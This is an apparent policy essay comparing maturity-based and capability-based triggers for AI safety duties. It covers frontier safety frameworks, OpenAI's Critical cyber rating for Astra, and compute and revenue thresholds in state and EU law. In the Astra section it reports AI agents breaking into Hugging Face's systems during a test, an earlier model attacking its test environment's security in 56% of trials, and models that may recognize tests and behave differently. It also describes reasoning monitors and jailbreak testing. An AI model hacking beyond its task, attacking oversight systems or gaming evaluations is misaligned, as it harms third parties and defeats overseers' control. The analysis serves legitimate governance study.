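The four models are mainly for companies that use AI or build it into their products. For developers of the most advanced systems, the nearest thing to a maturity rating is a score for their published safety policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve of these policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a policy received 0% if it did not mention the criterion and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the policies first, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

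Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The table gives the results for six of the twelve developers. Its last row shows what a developer would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
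| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best commitments combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

xAI's 16% is the average of its scores in the four areas, and its 5% for treating risks pulls it down most. One reason for that 5% is a score of zero for containment, which includes protecting a model from theft. On this subject xAI's policy says only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards", without saying what they are. Amazon scored 74% for containment, with nearly three pages of detail that name particular encryption standards. xAI did better on risk modeling (31%), where its policy describes five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

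Like the Future of Life Institute's grades, these scores may understate what a developer does if it publishes little. SaferAI's researchers add that a developer may do less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had promised to share such results. The scores are also weak evidence of whether a process is any good. A developer gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous system in time.

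Rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since it had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

The study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 are more recent, but they cover other conduct as well as written policies, so comparing them with the study would not show whether any developer's risk management had improved.

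### The argument for asking less of less mature organizations

The claim that less mature developers should owe less needs a separate argument, which usually rests on feasibility and proportionality. On this view, an organization cannot meet duties without the means to do so, and it has to build those means in a certain order. If the law required everything at once, small firms would close and the largest companies would face less competition. Leniency would also add little risk, because most small developers pose little danger, so duties should grow with maturity.

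Each of these premises is at least partly true, but none of them gets as far as the conclusion.

### Duties beyond an organization's means

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a proposal for settling which people and AI agents may make which decisions in a company, includes a six-level maturity model. It argues that an enterprise with no formal governance of this kind should not have to reach full maturity "in a single step". This is hard to disagree with, because a new firm could not give a regulator a year of incident records within days unless it made them up.

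But most safety duties apply only to organizations that choose to do something risky. A café that cannot afford a refrigerator still may not keep raw chicken on the counter, but it can sell something else until it buys one. Similarly, a developer that cannot yet protect a dangerous system can usually comply by not running it. This may be very expensive, but it requires hardly any organizational skill. The premise is stronger when stopping would no longer help. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, so it makes sense to ask only for what it can still do, such as warning people about the risks.

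Organizations that cannot meet every safety duty can usually meet some. Naver scored only 10% overall in the SaferAI study, but it scored 90% on testing frequency because it commits to testing its systems every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. SaferAI argues that one developer's specific commitment makes it harder for others to call that commitment impractical. Naver's promise is weaker evidence of feasibility than completed tests would be, but it suggests that regulators should judge feasibility one duty at a time, because an organization with a low overall rating may still be able to meet a particular duty.

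### Building practices in order

Some practices depend on others. Curtis observed that software teams drop peer reviews under pressure unless managers can protect the reviews. Vorvoreanu and colleagues found that progress in one dimension often depends on progress in another. They also report that the early levels often take the most work, because an organization may have to create processes from nothing. Later, it may only need to formalize or connect the ones it has.

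The order varies between firms, however. According to Dotan and colleagues, Microsoft's model puts senior management's support at the last stage. That may suit a large corporation, but in small firms the push for responsible practices typically comes from the founder, so this support comes first. One startup told them it feared that its lack of written company-wide policies would hide the ethics work it was already doing. Regulators would misjudge firms like this one if the law fixed a sequence based on large corporations. Even if the sequence were correct, a developer could use it only to decide what to build next, and a regulator would still need another way to decide what the developer may safely run in the meantime.

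The argument also depends on organizations continuing to mature, but duties that scale with maturity give them a reason to stop. To reach each new level, a company would have to do the work of improving and then take on the duties that came with the level. Because the early steps already take the most effort, the added duties could do the most harm to companies with the fewest safeguards.

A company could look less mature by disclosing less, even while it kept improving. SaferAI gave 0% for anything a policy didn't address. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) scored 35 companies' publicly described uses of AI agents and counted missing evidence as missing capability. All 35 scored in the lowest band of its five-level model, though some may have had controls they never described publicly.

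In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) measured how much such ratings depend on the evidence assessors see. Their model grades a released AI agent, not the organization behind it, and places it on one of eight levels according to the evidence for 40 features, such as limits on how long it can run. They applied it to 30 agents with public code, using language models as judges. The level stayed the same for 27 of the 30 agents when the judges looked at the same evidence again, but for only 11 of 22 when they saw a different selection of evidence.

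Counting silence against a company makes sense when a high level brings rewards, but under maturity-scaled duties the same scoring rule would reward secrecy.

A regulator could reduce this problem with a deadline. New developers might have lighter duties for two years and then face the full set, whatever their maturity level. They would have little reason to remain immature, but their duties would then depend on how long they had been operating rather than on maturity. Software organizations also needed roughly two years to climb a single level of the CMM, so many developers would still be unprepared at the deadline.

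### Fixed costs and small firms

Many compliance costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a required set of tests costs $2 million. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Dotan and colleagues add that large technology companies lobby for rules that favor them, and that these rules may not suit smaller firms.

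This is a good argument for helping small or poor companies, but maturity is the wrong way to identify them, since a rich company like xAI can be immature and a small one like Keymind can be mature. Large companies could also benefit from the maturity scale. Microsoft and Salesforce have published maturity models, and a regulator who adopted one would judge small firms by a large firm's idea of good practice.

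A government could help small developers more directly by simplifying its forms, paying for tests or providing shared secure computing facilities. None of these measures would leave a dangerous system less protected. Some safeguards would still be expensive, though, and some small firms would have to stay out of the riskiest work. The resulting loss of competition has to be weighed against the harm that an unprotected system could do.

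### Developers that pose little danger

Most small firms that build AI products work far from the frontier of AI capability. A firm that makes a booking assistant for hairdressers has no reason to test whether the assistant can help someone design a biological weapon, and a law requiring that test would waste time.

However, the firm is harmless because its system's capabilities are limited, not because its processes are immature. A rule based on capability would exempt it too. Dotan and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already aims many of its governance requirements at high-risk systems, which lets companies without such systems argue that the law is not relevant to them. Dotan and colleagues saw this as a drawback because they wanted a model for every AI system, but focusing on high-risk systems keeps obligations proportionate to risk.

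If ninety-nine of a hundred immature developers have harmless systems and one has a system that can break into other companies' networks, duties scaled to maturity would give all hundred the same short list. Duties triggered by capability would be just as light for the ninety-nine, so only the developer with the dangerous system would benefit from using maturity as the trigger.

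## How capability thresholds work in frontier developers' safety frameworks

A rule that puts heavy duties on the few dangerous AI systems works only if someone can identify them. The leading AI developers try to do this in their frontier safety frameworks by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply specified safeguards.

### From a feared harm to a decision

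A developer starts with a threat model, which describes a route to severe harm. For example, it might describe someone with an undergraduate biology degree who wants to turn a virus into a weapon. Much of the theory is in textbooks, but this person keeps failing at laboratory steps that experienced scientists have learned through practice.

The developer then asks what an AI system would have to do for this person to succeed, and makes that ability the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

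Developers can't directly test whether a model would help a beginner build a weapon, because volunteers would have to build one. They use substitutes instead, such as questions about laboratory problems or harmless tasks that need the same skills. A model could answer the questions well and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory, so choosing the tests involves some guesswork.

Testers next try to draw out the model's full capabilities, a step called elicitation. They typically give the model tools and repeated attempts, and switch off the system's filters because a thief or a clever user might get around them. Anthropic once set aside 1% of compute for this work. In October 2024 it replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries.

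Even a good test measures a model only as it is on the day of the test. The developer may go on training it, and users may find better ways to draw out its abilities, so developers try to act before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic used to keep a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which multiplies the growth in training compute by the growth in the efficiency of training methods. It ran a full assessment at every fourfold increase, so the buffer covered the growth between assessments with some to spare. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large one should be. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

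If the developer cannot make that case, it must apply the safeguards paired with the threshold. In the biology example, these include filters for dangerous requests, special access for trusted researchers, and protection of the weights against theft. The developer then judges whether the safeguards work and proceeds if they do. If they don't and the framework has a stop rule, it holds the model back. Each of these steps takes specialists whom a small developer may not have.

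### Capability, risk and compute

A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold because risk also depends on how likely harm is once safeguards are in place and how severe it would be. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen is over the capability threshold whether it runs on a disconnected computer or a public website, but the risk is far greater on the website. A risk threshold might limit a developer to at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Developers rarely publish such figures, presumably because they would struggle to show they had met them.

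The frameworks use capability to decide when duties begin and a looser judgment of risk to decide when a developer has done enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, says that the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The capability level is fairly specific, but "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, likewise lists risk tiers and has a separate step for deciding whether to accept a risk.

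Some laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a trigger for obligations, partly because developers know it without running tests. But compute measures neither capability nor risk, and a given amount produces more capable models as training methods improve. If efficiency triples in a year, a new model can match last year's with a third of the compute.

### The frameworks now in force

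METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It describes elements including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The companies differ most in how firmly they commit to halting.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. For each of its four thresholds, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

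| What the system can do | What Anthropic plans | What Anthropic recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep up its existing filters, access controls, jailbreak testing and security, or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
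| Stand in for the few hundred specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend these protections to more kinds of use, and share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences, given heavy reliance on it and wide access to sensitive assets | Report on the system's abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the overall risk | A strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage |
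| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Log and analyze all critical AI development, test the model's alignment, and research far stronger security | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the model itself |

Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds because the one for sabotage depends partly on what a company lets its system access. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, but OpenAI has one that is.

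A capability threshold can take a lot of detail to define precisely. Anthropic, for example, will treat its research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

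Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

The biggest change in the 2026 rewrite was to the commitment to pause. As GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

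Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case it would wait until its own were at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest.

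A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic may also pause at other times, and it has done so. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Outsiders have less basis for predicting such pauses now that the company has given up its unconditional promise to stop.

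Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold may not be deployed until the company has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the next threshold, "Critical", that requirement also applies during development, even if nobody plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

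Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) says the third version of its framework defines these levels more sharply, to single out the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. The company uses early-warning tests, applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. In April 2026, version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Having more than one level per domain is useful because a single threshold gives a developer no formal reason to act until a model is already very dangerous.

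### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model the company rated Critical in any form. It crossed the threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

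On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. Without waiting for proof, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the next few weeks while it gathered more evidence and strengthened its protections.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

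Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, also reports a sharp increase. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category, so a model can evidently cross OpenAI's highest threshold and still fail at some of what the best human attackers do.

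At the Critical level, OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably and added stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. In tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring around the model had to catch the remaining 8.5%.

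The danger from the model itself had already appeared in an earlier incident, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity. Constantin put their computing overhead at about 20%.

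OpenAI decided that these safeguards were sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. The release came less than four weeks after the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating.

The framework was only partly responsible for the delay. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, including some of Astra's, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the main one on August 28, after meeting new security requirements. The company might well have paused training without any capability threshold. The rating gave it a further reason to strengthen safeguards during development and to restrict access at release.

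In November OpenAI gave the same rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute then published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests of both models and GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had followed good security practice and not planted any way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

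| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models met the Critical threshold. The results mainly concern the ability to attack a defended target from start to finish, while OpenAI's browser and operating system tests are more relevant to finding unknown flaws. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it.

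The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure capability, but it does not show whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimized the risk, and outsiders have much less evidence about that.

### The argument for capability-triggered duties

The argument starts from the claim that an AI system cannot cause a given harm without the abilities that harm requires. A booking assistant that cannot write an exploit will not break into a power company, however carelessly its developer runs it. The claim is hard to dispute for misuse, but sabotage also requires access, which the company using the system controls.

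Another part of the argument is that the possible damage doesn't depend on who built the system. Astra's browser attack would have worked just as well if the forty-person firm had trained the model. The likelihood of damage does depend on the developer, since a firm with poor security is more likely to have its weights stolen. But that is a reason to worry more about less mature developers, so it cannot justify asking less of them.

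Basing the duty on the danger also requires a moral premise, that people entitled to protection from a large company's system are entitled to the same protection from a small company's equally dangerous one. The people whose hospital or bank a system might attack have not agreed to bear more risk because the developer is new or short of staff. Society does accept some extra risk for the sake of competition and invention, but usually when the possible harm is limited, and the frameworks set their thresholds at severe harm.

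Finally, a capability threshold works only if someone can recognize the dangerous ability in time and safeguards exist that can reduce the risk. Otherwise, the threshold would trigger too late or require safeguards that don't exist. If no safeguard is adequate, the developer can still comply with a rule that requires it to stop, as long as nobody has already published the model's weights.

If all of this is true, safety duties should start when a system has a dangerous ability, whoever built it, and developers whose systems lack such abilities should be exempt. The claim that these abilities can be recognized in time is the most open to challenge, and two of the main objections dispute it.

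### Dangerous abilities are hard to measure

Developers have had trouble defining what they want to measure. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. It had given up predefined tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or flag models that were still far from dangerous.

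A test also stops showing how much more capable one model is than another once every new model gets full marks. OpenAI had to replace ExploitBench because Astra got everything right and might have seen the answers. The AI Security Institute spent five months on Zero Energy, and both Astra models beat it the first time the institute tested them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. Anthropic acknowledges that models may also learn to recognize tests and behave differently in them.

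One reply is to require safeguards unless a developer can show that its system is safely below the threshold, so that poor tests lead to more caution. Anthropic's 2024 requirement for an affirmative case worked this way, and so did OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out Critical capability. Under this rule, the forty-person firm could not avoid its duties by saying that it had no testers.

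However, most of the ninety-nine harmless developers have no testers either. If each had to prove that its product could not help build a weapon, the rule would lose the advantage of leaving them alone. It therefore needs a simple first screen that lets obviously weak systems through without a full set of tests. The screen must rarely let a dangerous system through, but it doesn't have to measure danger accurately.

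The measurement problem is also a weak reason to use maturity as the trigger, because maturity ratings can change depending on who does the appraisal and what evidence they see. A hacking test at least has a clear result, since the model either gets into the network or fails.

### A developer may prefer not to look

If a finding triggers expensive duties, a developer can save money by testing less thoroughly. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One pays experts to spend a month drawing out everything its model can do, finds that the model has crossed a threshold, and delays its release. The other runs a few standard tests in an afternoon, finds nothing alarming, and launches. The first company is worse off because it tested more carefully.

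A framework's wording can let a developer delay its own obligations. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so a slow or reluctant assessment would postpone the deadline. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used this loophole, but if a regulator copied the wording into law, every developer the law covered could use it.

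The remedy is to require testing on a trigger that doesn't depend on test results. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made to a model after its main training, regardless of the expected results. Anthropic had lengthened that interval from three months because frequent deadlines led staff to focus on finishing assessments instead of improving them. A company can meet a testing schedule with shallow tests, so the rule also has to address their quality.

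Outside testers, such as the AI Security Institute, can help because they don't lose money when they find a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the research organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Such arrangements make it harder for a developer to ignore problems, but so far they are voluntary, so a developer that would rather not know could decline.

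### Developers write and grade their own thresholds

A company that sets its own threshold can set it too high. In 2025, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity as vague and said its Critical level seemed "extremely high". It warned that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before being able to automate attacks. It also said it was unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough. Astra reached the Critical level in 2026, which showed that the threshold was attainable, but the complaint about assurance still applies because OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

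A company can also revise a threshold or its safeguards when they become inconvenient. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its next security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it put that standard into effect for a new model. Anthropic said that dangerous users were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that only a few employees could steal one. This may be correct, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company had learned something about the threat or had found the original standard too difficult to meet.

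The 2026 rewrite drew much stronger criticism. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the internet forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. A company that can rewrite its own policy is not tightly bound by it, although it may lose trust by doing so.

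Some revisions are justified because they correct mistakes in the original framework. Anthropic's early policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but the company later concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not call for them. Companies will also sometimes rate their own models against their short-term interest, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra a Critical rating that brought delays and restrictions. But the rating also publicized that the model was very powerful, so it may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems.

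A better reply is that this objection concerns who applies the thresholds, and would be just as serious if developers graded their own maturity. A law could set capability thresholds and have outsiders decide whether a model had crossed them and whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably to have third parties judge developers' safety arguments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies.

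Officials would face the same measurement problems, and they would probably revise a statute more slowly than Anthropic revises its policy. But a law would remove much of the reason Anthropic gives for not promising to stop on its own, because competitors under the same law would have to stop too.

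## Compute, revenue and research spending as legal triggers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI. In practice, whether these laws apply depends on how much computing power a developer used in training and, under the American laws, also on its revenue. None of them requires a maturity rating, and only the European law mentions capability in its trigger.

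### Why lawmakers use proxies

A developer needs to know whether a law applies before it starts a project, but it cannot know this if the trigger is capability, because the system does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify, and that experts disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. They think a law for frontier AI should help answer these questions. A law that applied only after someone had answered them would come too late to help, and would give developers a reason not to investigate.

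Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote this in 2025, and it is less true of hacking now that OpenAI has rated two models Critical and a government institute's tests have supported the rating. In a footnote, they accept that a law might cover any developer whose system clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft the trigger cautiously. But even a clear test result comes after most of the training is over.

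Maturity is an awkward legal trigger because officials would have to appraise every developer, including all the makers of booking assistants, before anyone knew which duties applied to whom. A company could also dispute its rating in court. With revenue, officials could use the accounts that companies already keep.

Lawmakers use proxies, which are easily observed quantities that stand in for what they care about. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, just as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is, and that governments set them anyway. But a speed limit works because speed is closely related to danger. Training compute and revenue need a similar relationship to the danger from an AI system, and that relationship may not last.

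### California's two tiers

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations counted as training compute. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research had found that models above this threshold were especially likely to be dangerous. The bill's supporters mostly saw the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics objected that computing would get cheaper until the threshold covered ordinary models, so legislators added a second condition, that the training compute had cost at least $100 million.

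The second condition is also a problem because it makes coverage depend on the price of renting chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. If the rent fell by half, the same training would cost about $69 million. The model would be just as capable, but the bill would not have covered it.

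The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It replaced the cost condition with a revenue condition that divides developers into two tiers, as Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map* describes. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is also a "large frontier developer".

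All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model when they release it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report such risks.

Large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to them, so smaller frontier developers have less incentive to comply with the duties they do have.

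SB 53 addresses capability and maturity through its requirements for large developers rather than through its triggers. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and SB 53 does not itself require it to hold back a model that crosses them. If a developer promised in its framework to hold back a dangerous model, releasing the model anyway would break the law, but the developer could first rewrite the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

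An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits before passing the bill. The higher threshold moved a developer with $300 million in revenue from the heavier tier to the lighter one without any change in its models or processes. Dropping the audits left the state relying largely on developers' own reports.

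Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called the bill's compute threshold "an acceptable starting point", while warning that it might miss some powerful models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and introduced California's $500 million revenue threshold. She signed the amended act on March 27, 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). The act requires large developers,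 starting in January 2027, to publish safety plans, report catastrophic incidents within 72 hours, and accept oversight by the state's Department of Financial Services. California usually allows 15 days for incident reports.

Illinois's SB 315 brought back the audits that California had dropped. It builds on the other two laws and also requires developers to hire an independent auditor to review whether they comply with their own policies (Fortune, 2026). Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that this applies only to the largest developers. Such an audit is the closest any of these laws comes to a maturity appraisal, since it checks whether an organization does what its documents describe. It could expose a company that bypassed its own process under pressure, as IBM did on the air traffic control project, but a company that followed a weak policy would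 pass.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these laws, and in similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks. The consensus is also that this requirement should apply mostly to companies that are already rich.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, regardless of the provider's revenue. The Act presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

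The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider above the compute threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its results on capability tests or its number of users. Compute is thus a first screen for capability. Officials can correct its errors, but only for models they know about, and a small developer below the threshold has no duty to announce that its model is unexpectedly powerful.

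The code of practice, a voluntary document that shows how to comply with the Act, gives smaller providers some relief. It states that small and medium-sized companies may need simpler ways to meet its commitments, and lets them ask the EU's AI Office for support in arranging outside evaluations. This relief doesn't remove a company's model from the systemic-risk category. A government could similarly help poor developers with testing costs without exempting dangerous systems.

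### The case for regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think all model-based triggers, including compute thresholds, target the wrong thing. The sample clause for their entity-based alternative covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covering planned spending lets the law apply to a new, well-funded laboratory before it has trained anything.

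One argument for regulating AI companies as institutions is that frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. American law regulates medicines mainly product by product, which suits a product that takes years to develop and does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Under this argument, AI companies need similar oversight because they keep changing their models after release and have to keep defending them against new attacks.

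Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers fine-tune models, combine them and add software around them, sometimes every few weeks. If a law requires a report for each new model, lawyers will argue over which changes qualify. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in any of its systems, and also whenever it made a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially.

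The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so a spending trigger should need fewer updates. A high threshold exempts startups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of companies.

A company might try to stay under a research spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

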